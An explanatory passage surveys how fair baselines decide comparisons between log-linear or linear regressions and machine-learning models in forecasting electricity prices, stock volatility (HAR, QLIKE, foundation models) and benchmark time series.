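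Copying a benchmark's error from an older paper is risky because some periods are harder to forecast than others. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, applied a standard regression to German prices before, during and after the energy crisis that began in 2021. The regression's average error was €7.88 per megawatt-hour before the crisis, €32.54 during it and €17.01 in the following year. A researcher who tested this regression on the last period and compared the result with a figure copied from the crisis would find a 48% lower error, even though the model was the same. Whigham and colleagues compared their linear baseline with older neural-network results, which may have favored the baseline for the same reason.

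Unequal tuning is harder to see, because papers often describe in detail how a new model was tuned but only name the benchmark. If a researcher tries 500 settings for a network but uses a software package's default penalty for the regression, the difference in error reflects both the model and the extra tuning. Ridge regression has only one penalty to tune, so leaving it at the default saves little work.

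### How often researchers use weak baselines

The best count of weak baselines comes from physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity vary over space and time. Engineers solve them with numerical methods that can take hours of computing, and many papers propose neural networks as a faster substitute. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers on fluid-related equations that compared a network's speed with that of a standard method. The baselines here are numerical methods rather than regressions, but a weak one also makes the new method look better than it is.

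They set two conditions for a fair comparison. First, the two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard method can always run faster on a coarser grid. For example, halving the resolution in two dimensions of space and in time cuts the work to roughly an eighth. Comparing a less accurate network with a standard method on a fine grid therefore overstates the network's speed advantage, because the standard method could also have traded accuracy for speed. Second, the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved.

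Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used an inefficient baseline or compared speeds at unequal accuracy. The baseline was inefficient in 25 of these, and the other 35 had only the accuracy problem. Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One network went from 12 times faster than its baseline to between 35 and 500 times slower. Another, from a highly cited paper, was still faster than its baseline, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000.

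The reviewers judged the papers themselves, which leaves room for error, although when they were unsure whether a paper met a condition, they counted it as met. The ten replications were mostly of highly cited papers on simple problems, so the rate of seven in ten may not hold for the whole field. The review also covers only one area of physics, so it would be a mistake to apply the 79% to forecasting.

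Researchers seldom publish negative results, so readers cannot easily use them to correct for weak baselines. In a random sample examined by McGreivy and Hakim, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative results. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods at this task. Only 5 of those abstracts mentioned the network's efficiency relative to standard methods, compared with 61 of the 76 abstracts of papers that claimed an advantage.

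They attribute the problem partly to incentives, since journals and conferences prefer positive results, and partly to a lack of expertise. Choosing a fast numerical method for a particular equation is hard even for specialists in numerical methods, and many people who build neural networks are not specialists. A log-linear regression is much easier to fit well, so lack of expertise is a weaker excuse for a poor baseline in forecasting.

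Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, found a similar problem in electricity-price forecasting. Papers proposing machine-learning models usually compared them with simple statistical methods, papers proposing advanced statistical methods usually compared them with simple machine-learning models, and each group reported that its own approach was better. Some tests covered only a week or a single day. After 28 papers on deep learning, it was still unclear which models were best.

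### When the complex model is the weak one

A researcher who favors regression can make the opposite mistake by running a neural network with default settings and declaring that it fails. Lago and colleagues describe two studies with badly tuned networks, although the researchers in both were promoting networks of their own. In one study, the researchers copied an existing network's settings from work on a different market with different inputs, and did not retune them. In the other, the existing network had an error of 2 on its training data and 20 on the test data, while the other models had errors of about 6 in training and 9 to 12 in testing. The existing network had clearly overfitted, so beating it was weak evidence for the new network.

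Identical preprocessing can also be unfair. Xing and Kaheh forecast hourly electricity demand with an LSTM, a neural network that reads past values in order. They first gave it the same table of inputs as two models built from decision trees. Each row held the current conditions and a few past values. The LSTM had a root mean square error of 0.140, against 0.018 for the better tree model. They then trained the same network on unbroken sequences of past hours and reported an error of 0.002.

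The direction of this result is plausible, but the size is not. R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. On the same test data and scale, a fall in error from 0.140 to 0.002 would shrink the unexplained share of the variance several thousandfold. The reported R² values, 0.626 and 0.970, mean that this share fell from 37% to 3%, so the error shrank by a factor of about 3.5. The two errors are therefore probably on different scales. The repaired network's R² was still lower than those of the two tree models, which were 0.983 and 0.994. Suitable preprocessing removed most of the network's disadvantage, but these figures do not show that it became the best model. The comparison also did not include persistence or a linear regression.

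### A shared benchmark for electricity prices

Lago and colleagues responded to the unfair comparisons in their field by publishing a strong regression that anyone could run. In many electricity markets, an auction each day sets all 24 hourly prices for the next day. Their benchmark, the Lasso Estimated AutoRegressive model (LEAR), has a separate linear regression for each hour. Each regression has 247 candidate inputs:

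- 96 past prices, for every hour of the previous three days and of the same day a week earlier
- 144 values from two published forecasts, such as electricity demand and wind power, for the day itself, the day before and a week before
- 7 indicators for the day of the week.

Least squares would overfit with so many inputs, so LEAR uses the lasso, which chooses the coefficients θ that minimize

Σ (price − forecast)² + λ Σ |θᵢ|

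The second term, the penalty, sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects the inputs. A larger λ removes more inputs. LEAR updates λ and refits all the coefficients every day. Lago and colleagues fitted it to periods of 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years and 4 years, because earlier work had found that combining short and long periods gives better forecasts.

LEAR is closely related to a log-linear regression, but electricity prices can be zero or negative, so it cannot use logarithms. It transforms prices with the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

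asinh(x) = log(x + √(x² + 1))

This is defined for every price and is close to log(2x) for large positive prices. Like log(1 + y), it gives results that depend on the units, so everyone who uses the benchmark has to scale prices the same way. Shared code ensures this.

Lago and colleagues released the code and six years of data from each of five markets, with the last two years set aside for testing. They also released LEAR's forecasts for those two years. A researcher with a new model can therefore run a Diebold–Mariano test against LEAR without fitting the regression, and has little excuse for using a weaker baseline.

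El Mahtout and Ziel followed this practice when they proposed a hybrid model that adds a small neural network to a linear regression. They compared it with LEAR and with the deep neural network that Lago and colleagues had released alongside LEAR, using two years of prices ending in January 2025. They also reported results for purely linear versions of their own model, so readers can separate the neural network's contribution from that of the rest of the method.

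| Model | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 16.16 | 13.24 |
| Deep neural network from 2020 | 13.95 | 12.54 |
| Best single new linear model | 13.52 | 11.83 |
| Best weighted average of ten new linear models | 12.58 | 11.25 |
| Best weighted average of ten new hybrid models | 11.55 | 10.79 |

*Mean absolute error in euros per megawatt-hour. Germany includes Luxembourg.*

The best hybrid average had an error 29% lower than LEAR's in Germany and 19% lower in Spain, but only 8% and 4% lower than that of the best average of linear models. Most of the advantage over LEAR therefore came from better linear modeling and from averaging, and the smaller figures are better estimates of the neural network's contribution. The older deep network also beat LEAR in both countries but lost to a single new linear model, so its advantage over LEAR did not show that the task needed a nonlinear model.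 The "best" models in the table are those with the lowest test error, which slightly overstates the accuracy of both the new linear models and the hybrids.

Some of LEAR's disadvantage came from how El Mahtout and Ziel set it up. They added fuel and carbon prices to its inputs so that it had similar information to their own models, but they gave it solar and wind power as a single total, while their models received them separately. They also fitted it to a single two-year period rather than a combination of short and long ones. For their own models, they tuned the fitting period along with the other settings, in 500 trials for each type of model.

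The results also show that a shared benchmark can become weak over time. In 2020, Lago and colleagues could argue that LEAR was perhaps the most accurate linear model for electricity prices. By 2026, newer linear models had errors 11% to 16% lower on the same test data. Using LEAR still avoids comparisons with much weaker baselines, but a paper that claims nonlinear modeling is needed now has to beat the newer linear models as well.

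### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair protocol places the same demands on the regression and on its rival:

- **Information.** Both models should have access to the same data at each forecast origin, in the form that suits each of them. For an LSTM that means unbroken sequences, and for a regression it means logarithms, past values, curves and plausible interactions.
- **Refitting.** Both should be refitted equally often, unless the researcher shows that it makes no difference. A network retrained every month has an unfair advantage over a volatility regression such as HAR whose coefficients are years old.
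- **Tuning.** The researcher should tune both on data from before the test period until more trials stop helping. This rarely means an equal number of trials, because 20 values may be plenty for a single penalty while a network with ten settings may need hundreds of combinations. If the best value is at the edge of the range, as it was for most of the mouse recordings, the range should be wider.
- **Scoring.** Both should forecast the same actual outcomes on the same dates, without smoothing. Persistence, or its seasonal version, should be in the table too.
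- **Older models.** The researcher should run them again on the new data and tune them again. Reproducing a published result first is a good check that the code works.

McGreivy and Hakim add that every paper should explain why its baseline is a strong one. Researchers who are unsure should ask a specialist in the simple method and state their uncertainty in the paper. They also recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone runs the experiments. Researchers then have much less reason to neglect the baseline, because the paper will appear whichever model wins.

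## Log-linear regression against machine learning in volatility forecasting

Banks and investors use forecasts of asset-price volatility to set risk limits, price options and decide how much of an asset to hold. The standard benchmark for these forecasts is a short linear regression, often in logarithms, and researchers have tested most kinds of machine-learning model against it. Studies disagree about whether machine learning improves the forecasts. Much of the disagreement depends on how often researchers refit the regression, how they convert its forecasts back to the original units and which loss function they choose.

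### Realized volatility and the HAR regression

Nobody can observe volatility directly, but researchers can estimate one day's volatility from the price movements within that day. They usually take the return r in each five-minute interval and add up the squares:

RV = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²

The realized variance is the sum of the day's squared intraday returns, and its square root, σ, is the realized volatility. A U.S. trading day has 78 five-minute intervals. If a price moved by 0.1% in each of them, the realized variance would be 0.000078 and the realized volatility 0.88% a day, or about 14% a year.

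Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, reports that for 40 U.S. stocks the correlation between one day's realized variance and the next day's averages 0.60, and that it is still 0.10 at a lag of 22 trading days, about a month. A few extreme days pull the average variance 66% above the median, and taking logarithms removes most of this skew.

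In 2009 Fulvio Corsi proposed the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which forecasts tomorrow's volatility from three averages of past volatility:

σₜ₊₁ = b₀ + b₁dₜ + b₂wₜ + b₃mₜ + ε

Here dₜ is the latest day's volatility, wₜ is the average over the last five trading days and mₜ is the average over the last 22. The log form, Log-HAR, is a log-linear regression:

log σₜ₊₁ = b₀ + b₁ log dₜ + b₂ log wₜ + b₃ log mₜ + ε

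The three averages let the model use a month of data with only three slopes, whereas an ordinary autoregression would need 22. If b₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 0.3 and b₃ = 0.2 in the first equation, the latest day has a total weight of 0.4 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/22, or 0.469, because it enters all three averages. Each of the four days before it has a weight of 0.069, and each of the remaining 17 has a weight of 0.009.

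Log-HAR reacts less than HAR to sudden spikes. Suppose volatility has a long-run level of 1% a day and has averaged 1% over the past month and 1.5% over the past week, but jumped to 3% today. If both models have the same slopes, and intercepts that match the long-run level, HAR forecasts 1.95% for tomorrow and Log-HAR forecasts 1.75%, before any correction for retransforming from logs.

Some researchers use realized variance instead of volatility, and some average the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. To forecast more than one day ahead, researchers either feed each forecast back into the equation as if it were the latest observation or fit a separate regression for each horizon.

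### The QLIKE loss

Volatility researchers often score forecasts with QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood. For a variance forecast F, the loss is

QLIKE = RV/F − log(RV/F) − 1

The QLIKE loss is zero when the forecast equals the realized variance and positive otherwise. It penalizes low forecasts more than high ones. A forecast of half the realized variance has a loss of 0.307, while a forecast that is too high by the same amount, at 1.5 times the realized variance, has a loss of 0.072. Even a forecast of twice the realized variance, which is off by the same factor as the low forecast, has a loss of 0.193. The asymmetry arises because the loss includes the ratio of realized variance to the forecast, which grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, while for high forecasts only the logarithmic term grows. This suits risk management, where underestimating risk usually costs more than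 overestimating it.

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so a 20% miss counts the same on calm and turbulent days. Under squared error, misses during a few crises can determine how the models rank.

Expected QLIKE is lowest when the variance forecast, F, equals the mean of realized variance, E[RV]. The expected loss is E[RV]/F + log F plus terms that do not involve F, and its derivative, −E[RV]/F² + 1/F, is zero when F = E[RV]. Squaring a forecast of mean volatility gives a variance forecast that is too low, because the mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean.

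### Machine learning beats HAR, then fails to

The best-known evidence for machine learning comes from Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Volatility Forecasting*. They forecast the realized variance of 29 Dow Jones stocks, using data from 2001 to 2017, and compared several versions of HAR, including Log-HAR, with penalized regressions, tree-based models and neural networks, which they barely tuned.

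Machine learning was more accurate than HAR even when its only inputs were HAR's three averages, and its advantage grew with the horizon. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to persistence, because the machine-learning forecasts return to normal more slowly after a shock than HAR's do, and volatility also returns slowly. Extra predictors made machine learning more accurate still, but they improved the HAR models only slightly or made them worse unless a penalty limited overfitting.

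According to Brini, with only HAR's inputs, the neural networks had a squared error about 5% below HAR's one day ahead, but boosted trees did worse than HAR. The trees beat HAR only with extra predictors, and their lead was no longer significant once HAR had those predictors too.

In *HARd to Beat*, Audrino and Chassot (2024) reached the opposite conclusion using 1,445 U.S. stocks. They refitted HAR to the logarithm of realized variance every day, using the latest 630 trading days. They compared it with the lasso, random forests (averages of many decision trees), boosted trees and feedforward neural networks, all with 100 past values as inputs. The table shows results for January 2022 to late 2023. Weighted least squares is a version of HAR fitted with more weight on some days.

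| Model | Squared error of the logarithm | QLIKE | Among the best by squared error | Among the best by QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, least squares | 0.425 | 0.333 | 62% | 22% |
| HAR, weighted least squares | 0.432 | 0.314 | 38% | 73% |
| Lasso | 0.432 | 0.341 | 58% | 20% |
| Random forest | 0.451 | 0.350 | 47% | 25% |
| Boosted trees | 0.463 | 0.350 | 35% | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.559 | 0.477 | 11% | 15% |

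*Losses are averages over stocks. The last two columns give the share of stocks for which the model was in the 95% model confidence set.*

Adding the VIX, an index of the stock market's expected volatility, narrowed the gap between the lasso (QLIKE loss of 0.320) and the best HAR model (0.313), but it did not put any machine-learning model ahead on average.

The ranking of the two versions of HAR reverses between the loss functions, perhaps partly because of retransformation. Audrino and Chassot define QLIKE with the plain exponential of the log forecast, which underestimates the mean. A fitting method that produces slightly higher forecasts can therefore have a lower QLIKE and a higher squared error on the log scale, even if it tracks volatility no better.

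### Does infrequent refitting explain the earlier wins?

Audrino and Chassot argue that earlier studies favored machine learning because they fitted HAR badly. In their data from 2016 to 2021, HAR's error rose substantially when they refitted it less often than daily, even every two or five days. The best training window was about two and a half to four years.

They then compared the fitting schemes of six earlier studies. Audrino and Knaus (2016) found the lasso about as accurate as HAR, while Audrino, Sigrist and Ballinari (2020) improved on HAR by adding measures of investor sentiment and attention. Liu, Pantelous and von Mettenheim (2018) found that recurrent neural networks did better than HAR with small training samples but worse with large ones. Qiu (2021) beat HAR on Bitcoin with support vector regression. Zhang and colleagues (2023) and Christensen and colleagues reported gains from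 neural networks.

| Study | Window | Training days for HAR | Days between refits | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audrino and Knaus | Rolling | 200, 400, 1,000 or 2,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Audrino, Sigrist and Ballinari | Rolling | 502 | 1 | 19 |
| Christensen and colleagues | Rolling | Not stated | Not stated | 29 |
| Liu, Pantelous and von Mettenheim | Rolling | 22, 63, 126, 252 or 504 | 1 | 4 |
| Qiu | Rolling | 100 | 1 | 1 |
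| Zhang and colleagues | Expanding | 250 at the start | 250 | 100 |
| Audrino and Chassot | Rolling | 630 | 1 | 1,445 |

The table gives this argument only limited support. Four of the five earlier studies with a known scheme refitted HAR every day, so stale coefficients cannot explain their results. Qiu's 100-day window may have been too short, and the results of Liu and coauthors also suggest that HAR needs a long sample. Only Zhang and colleagues refitted rarely, and Audrino and Chassot themselves say that the networks in that study beat HAR at forecasting volatility within the day but lost this advantage for daily volatility.

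The results of Christensen and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. They trained their neural networks only once but moved HAR's training window forward over time. This difference probably favored HAR, but the networks still forecast volatility more accurately.

Audrino and Chassot's own comparison has the same imbalance. They trained the machine-learning models on data up to December 2020, chose their settings using 2021 data and never refitted them. By the end of the test, the training data for those models was almost three years out of date, while HAR's coefficients had been estimated the day before. Their result shows that a regression refitted daily can beat machine-learning models trained once, but not that it would beat the same models if they were updated regularly.

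Their reason was computing time. Refitting HAR 460 times for Apple's stock took under two seconds, while training and tuning the neural network once took about 25 seconds. At that rate, refitting the network daily for all 1,445 stocks would take about 190 days on one machine, but refitting it monthly would take about nine days, or less on several machines.

Brini measured the effect of infrequent refitting more directly, by refitting Log-HAR every 22 trading days instead of daily. Its QLIKE loss rose by 1.1% for forecasts one day ahead, 2.5% for five days and 0.5% for 22 days. These small increases are plausible because a regression fitted yesterday on 630 days shares 629 of them with one fitted today. The large deterioration that Audrino and Chassot found from skipping a few days is harder to explain with old coefficients alone.

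If these estimates carry over, unequal refitting could account for all of the lasso's 1.6% deficit in squared error against HAR, but it is unlikely to explain the neural network's 32% deficit. The network also seems to have trained badly for some stocks. With the VIX as an additional input, the network's median QLIKE improved from 0.310 to 0.294, but its average worsened from 0.477 to 0.571.

A fairer test would update the machine-learning models regularly. Brini fitted boosted trees, a feedforward network and an LSTM to each of 50 assets, using a rolling window of 1,000 days. All three used only past volatility as input. Their settings were chosen again every year, and they were refitted every 22 days. The table shows each model's QLIKE divided by that of Log-HAR, which was refitted daily.

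| Model, refitted every 22 days | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 1.011 | 1.025 | 1.005 |
| LSTM | 1.047 | 1.224 | 1.196 |
| Feedforward network | 1.142 | 1.215 | 1.203 |
| Boosted trees | 1.171 | 1.367 | 1.274 |

All three models did worse than Log-HAR on the same schedule. Part of the gap at longer horizons arises because these models forecast each horizon directly, while Log-HAR feeds its own forecasts back in. On eight of the assets, a linear regression that also forecast directly had a ratio of 1.140 at 22 days, and the machine-learning models did worse, at 1.28 to 1.54.

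The conflict with Christensen and colleagues remains partly unresolved. Their networks had 2,964 training days, but even with 1,000 days their squared errors ranged from 5% below to 1% above Log-HAR's. Brini's two networks had squared errors 15% to 23% above Log-HAR's when forecasting one day ahead. The studies also cover different assets and years, and Brini trained the networks to forecast log volatility instead of variance.

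The Federal Reserve paper *Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models* (Kılıç, 2026) provides further evidence that refitting is not the main issue. It compares econometric and machine-learning models on the S&P 500 index and 40 stocks, and refitting them quarterly instead of annually did not overturn the rankings. Machine learning sometimes beat HAR, but it did not consistently beat the best of a wider set of econometric models. The strongest econometric model one day ahead was a HAR that switches between hidden market states, such as calm and turbulent. At 22 days it was generally ARFIMA, a time-series model in which the effect of old shocks fades very slowly.

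### Nine foundation models against Log-HAR

A time-series foundation model avoids refitting. It is a neural network, usually large, pretrained on many series from fields such as weather, energy and retail. It forecasts a new series from that series' recent history without further training, which is known as zero-shot forecasting.

Brini compared nine of these foundation models with eight econometric ones on 40 U.S. stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, with data ending in January 2026. He refit the econometric models daily on a rolling window of 1,000 days. The foundation models received the same 1,000 days as input, except for Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), which accepts at most 512. Each model forecast volatility one, five and 22 trading days ahead, with at least 1,764 one-day forecasts for each asset.

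Brini used Log-HAR as the main benchmark, with the usual correction for retransformation. He divided each model's QLIKE on each asset by Log-HAR's and averaged the 50 ratios, so an average below 1 means the model did better than Log-HAR.

| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| ARFIMA | 1.016 | 1.060 | 1.104 |
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
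| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai-MoE | 1.025 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 1.057 | 1.092 | 1.180 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Of the nine models, only TTM beat Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1.1% to 1.6%. It is also the smallest, with about 855,000 parameters, compared with 200 million for TimesFM 2.5. One day ahead, the average loss across the nine models was about 10% higher than Log-HAR's.

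The margins are so narrow that a slightly weaker benchmark would have changed the conclusions. If Log-HAR had been refitted every 22 days instead of daily, TTM's lead at the five-day horizon would have grown from 1.1% to about 3.5%. At the one-day horizon, TimesFM and Sundial would have appeared to win by more than 1% instead of roughly tying.

The choice of scale matters even more. When Brini fitted HAR to realized variance instead of volatility, its one-day-ahead loss was 18.7% higher than Log-HAR's. Many published comparisons use HAR in this form. Seven of the nine foundation models, including both versions of Chronos-Bolt, would have beaten it by at least 10%, and Toto would have beaten it narrowly.

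### How much of the lead is a matter of level

Every model in Brini's study forecast too low a variance, partly because most of them forecast volatility, which Brini then squared. A model could therefore have a lower QLIKE either because it tracked volatility more closely or because its forecasts were higher on average.

Log-HAR's correction does not fix this problem. If log volatility is normal with mean m and variance v, mean volatility is exp(m + v/2), and squaring it gives exp(2m + v). Mean variance is exp(2m + 2v), which is higher by a factor of exp(v). Brini's correction raised volatility forecasts by about 4%, so v was about 0.08. Even if the errors were normal, the squared forecast was therefore about 8% too low.

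When Brini scored Log-HAR and two other log models on the higher formula, TTM's ratios became 1.014, 1.010 and 0.948, so it kept its lead only at 22 days. This adjustment did not change TTM's forecasts. A second adjustment, applied to all the models, multiplied each variance forecast by the average ratio of realized to forecast variance over that model's last 250 forecasts with known outcomes. TTM's ratios were then 1.016, 1.016 and 0.982. The table shows the second adjustment's effect on one-day-ahead forecasts.

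| Model | Average ratio of realized to forecast variance | QLIKE ratio as issued | QLIKE ratio after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 1.125 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TTM | 1.052 | 0.984 | 1.016 |
| Sundial | 1.125 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.151 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.203 | 1.039 | 0.983 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 1.223 | 1.065 | 0.991 |

TTM lost its lead after the adjustment because its forecasts were already the closest to the right level. TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt had forecast too low but followed volatility slightly better than Log-HAR. The adjustment therefore weakens the case for TTM one day ahead and strengthens the case for these three foundation models. It also requires a record of past errors, which a zero-shot forecast does not use.

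The level of the forecasts also explains why the loss functions disagree. At 22 days, TimesFM's squared error, averaged over all 50 assets, was 4.8% below Log-HAR's, but its average QLIKE ratio was 1.149. Realized variance was on average 56% above TimesFM's forecasts and 31% above Log-HAR's, and QLIKE heavily penalizes forecasts that are too low. On squared error alone, TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt would look better than the regression at every horizon.

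ARFIMA's ranking is just as sensitive. Its ratio at 22 days was 1.104 for the forecasts as issued, but 0.952 when both ARFIMA and Log-HAR used the formula for mean variance. The second figure fits Kılıç's finding that ARFIMA performs well at that horizon.

The logarithm helps the regression, so it might also help the neural networks. Brini gave them log volatility as input and converted their forecasts back with a similar correction. This lowered the one-day-ahead loss for seven of the nine networks. Sundial improved from 0.999 to 0.975, which beat TTM's best result, and had a lower loss than Log-HAR on 47 of the 50 assets. At five and 22 days, no model with log input beat Log-HAR on average, and TTM did worse with logarithms at every horizon. The gains again came mostly from the level of the forecasts, because converting back from logarithms raised most of the one-day-ahead forecasts.

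### Significance, leakage and value to an investor

TTM was in the 90% model confidence set for all 50 assets at every horizon. Log-HAR was in it for 94% of assets one day ahead, 98% at five days and 100% at 22 days, so the test could seldom distinguish the two on a single asset. Inclusion is weak evidence of quality here, because one day ahead a version of HAR with an extra term for price jumps stayed in the set for 92% of assets despite an average loss 18% above Log-HAR's. Exclusion is more informative, and the test excluded Chronos-Bolt for 94% of assets at that horizon.

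TTM's lead also varied over time. Before March 2020 it was slightly behind Log-HAR at 22 days, with a QLIKE of 0.360 against 0.353.

Foundation models raise a particular risk of data leakage, because their pretraining data may include market data from the test period. To check for this, Brini used the date on which each model's published weights last changed, since the model cannot have learned from later data. If leakage had helped a model, its loss should rise after that date relative to the average of HAR and three other econometric models, which had no access to future data. None of the 27 tests, one for each combination of foundation model and horizon, found a significant change.

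The check could miss a modest effect, because only 83 trading days remained for the newest model and 250 for TTM. Over those 250 days, TTM's ratios to Log-HAR were 1.005, 0.997 and 1.030, compared with 0.980, 0.988 and 0.983 before. In the only period certainly free of leakage, TTM therefore kept only a slight lead at five days and fell behind Log-HAR at the other two horizons. That may be chance, as the tests suggest, but the clean data alone do not show an advantage over Log-HAR.

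Brini valued the forecasts for an investor who wants constant volatility of 20% a year. The investor divides 20% by an asset's forecast volatility to find the share of wealth to hold in it, so a forecast of 25% means holding 80%. Under Brini's assumptions, a perfect forecast is worth 4% of wealth a year and Log-HAR's one-day forecasts are worth 3.54%. TTM's are worth 0.021 percentage points more, or about $210 a year on $1 million. The gain is slightly smaller at five days and not significant at 22 days. Audrino and Chassot used the same measure and valued their best HAR at 0.087 percentage points more than the lasso.

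Trading costs increase TTM's advantage in one-day-ahead forecasts to 0.207 points, mainly because its forecasts change less from day to day. The investor would trade about 24 times total wealth a year with TTM and 29 times with Log-HAR. Perfect forecasts would require trading 73 times total wealth a year, so after costs they would be worth 1.62% to this investor, compared with 2.57% for Log-HAR.

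### Averaging the regression with its rival

An equal-weight average of the volatility forecasts from the two leading models, TTM and Log-HAR, did slightly better than TTM alone at every horizon, with QLIKE ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982. The average was in the confidence set for at least 98% of assets.

Averaging can help even when two models make similar errors. Suppose their errors average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and k, where k is at least 1, and have correlation ρ. The variance of the averaged forecast's error is (1 + k² + 2kρ)/4, which is below 1, the better model's variance, whenever

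ρ < (3 − k²)/(2k)

One day ahead, the median k across assets was 1.008, which gives a threshold of about 0.984, and the median correlation was 0.973. The correlation was below the asset's own threshold for 37 of the 50 assets at that horizon but for only seven at 22 days. This condition applies to squared error, but Brini found that differences between the two models' forecasts also explained about 90% of the average forecast's gain in QLIKE over its two members.

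At short horizons, the gain from averaging Log-HAR with TTM is small enough that rescaling Log-HAR, without a neural network, roughly matches it. Rescaling the forecasts by their recent ratio of realized to forecast variance reduced Log-HAR's loss to 0.976 times the original one day ahead and 0.988 times at five days. At 22 days, the same rescaling raised the loss by 12.5%, so averaging was much safer.

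## Linear models against transformers and foundation models on general test suites

Machine-learning researchers compare forecasting models on test suites that mix electricity demand, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and other data. The simple baseline is usually a linear regression on a series' own past values, without logarithms. It easily beat the first generation of transformer forecasters and still performs about as well as many later models, although the best pretrained networks now do better on several kinds of task.

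### A one-layer model against the early transformers

A transformer is a neural network built around attention, a step that compares every part of the input with every other part. Transformers are the basis of today's language models, and from 2019 researchers adapted them to make forecasts hundreds of steps ahead. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared four of these adaptations against a single layer of weights.

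"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" gave two reasons to doubt the transformers. First, attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, which is what matters most in a time series, so designers have to add information about position. Second, earlier papers had compared transformers with weak baselines. Their non-transformer models forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in as an input, so errors built up over a long horizon, while most of the transformers forecast every step at once.

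Zeng and colleagues' model also forecasts every step at once:

forecast = Wx

Here x holds the last L values of a series, the forecast covers the next T values, and W is a table of weights with one row for each future step. Each row is a linear regression on the same L past values, and all the series in a dataset share one W. One variant, NLinear, subtracts the latest value from every input and adds it back to the forecast. The other, DLinear, splits the input into a moving average and a remainder, and applies a separate table of weights to each.

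The comparison used nine datasets, covering electricity transformers (the four ETT datasets), electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and cases of flu-like illness. They range from seven illness series over 966 weeks to 862 traffic series over 17,544 hours. Forecast horizons ran from 96 to 720 steps, or 24 to 60 weeks for illness. In most cases the linear models had errors 20% to 50% below those of FEDformer, the best of the transformers. On exchange rates, even persistence beat every transformer, by around 45%.

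The claim in the paper's abstract that the linear models won "in all cases" refers to the best linear version in each case. In a side experiment on ETTh1, one of the two hourly ETT datasets, FEDformer's squared error was 5% to 10% lower than the plain linear model's at all four horizons.

Other experiments in the paper help explain the result. When Zeng and colleagues randomly shuffled the inputs on the exchange-rate data, the linear model's error rose by 27%, but the average errors of three transformers changed by less than 0.2%, so those networks made almost no use of the order. On ETTh1, which has clearer cycles, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73% and the linear model's by 81%.

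They also simplified Informer, a well-known transformer, in stages. The full model's squared error on exchange rates 96 days ahead was 0.847. Replacing attention with linear layers raised the error to 1.003, then removing most of the other parts lowered it to 0.173, and finally reducing the network to one linear layer lowered it to 0.084. A few of the intermediate steps raised the error, but the single layer had the lowest error at every horizon on both datasets tested.

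In this test, longer inputs helped the linear models a great deal but did not help the transformers, which had access to the same histories. One likely reason for the linear models' improvement is that a regression can copy a cycle only if its inputs reach back far enough. With 96 hourly values, it can put weight on the same hour yesterday, but not on the same hour last week, which is 168 hours back.

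### Replies from later transformers

Later designs changed the transformer's input. PatchTST groups neighboring values into short segments, and iTransformer treats each whole series as one unit. Their lead over the linear models is small or absent. On one dataset in *vLinear* (2026), the mean absolute error averaged over four horizons was 0.400 for PatchTST, 0.407 for DLinear and 0.410 for iTransformer. The linear model that the paper proposes scored 0.378, though researchers tend to tune their own model most carefully.

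Gaps of one or two percent can easily disappear when someone else runs the comparison. Brigato et al. trained about 5,000 networks while tuning eight models on 14 datasets for *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026). They found that slight changes to the setup or error measure undermined the common belief that each newly published model improves on the last. This result applies to new linear models as much as to new transformers.

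### Four names for nearly the same regression

After 2023, researchers proposed several improved linear models, each with its own name and its own claim to be better. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that most of the differences are cosmetic. DLinear is the easiest case. Its moving average is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, so it can be written as Dx for some fixed table D. If B and C are the two tables of weights and c and d the two intercepts, the forecast is

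B(x − Dx) + C(Dx) + c + d = (B − BD + CD)x + (c + d)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear regression on x. Conversely, setting both B and C to any table A gives Ax, so DLinear can represent exactly the same functions as the plain model, though it has twice as many weights.

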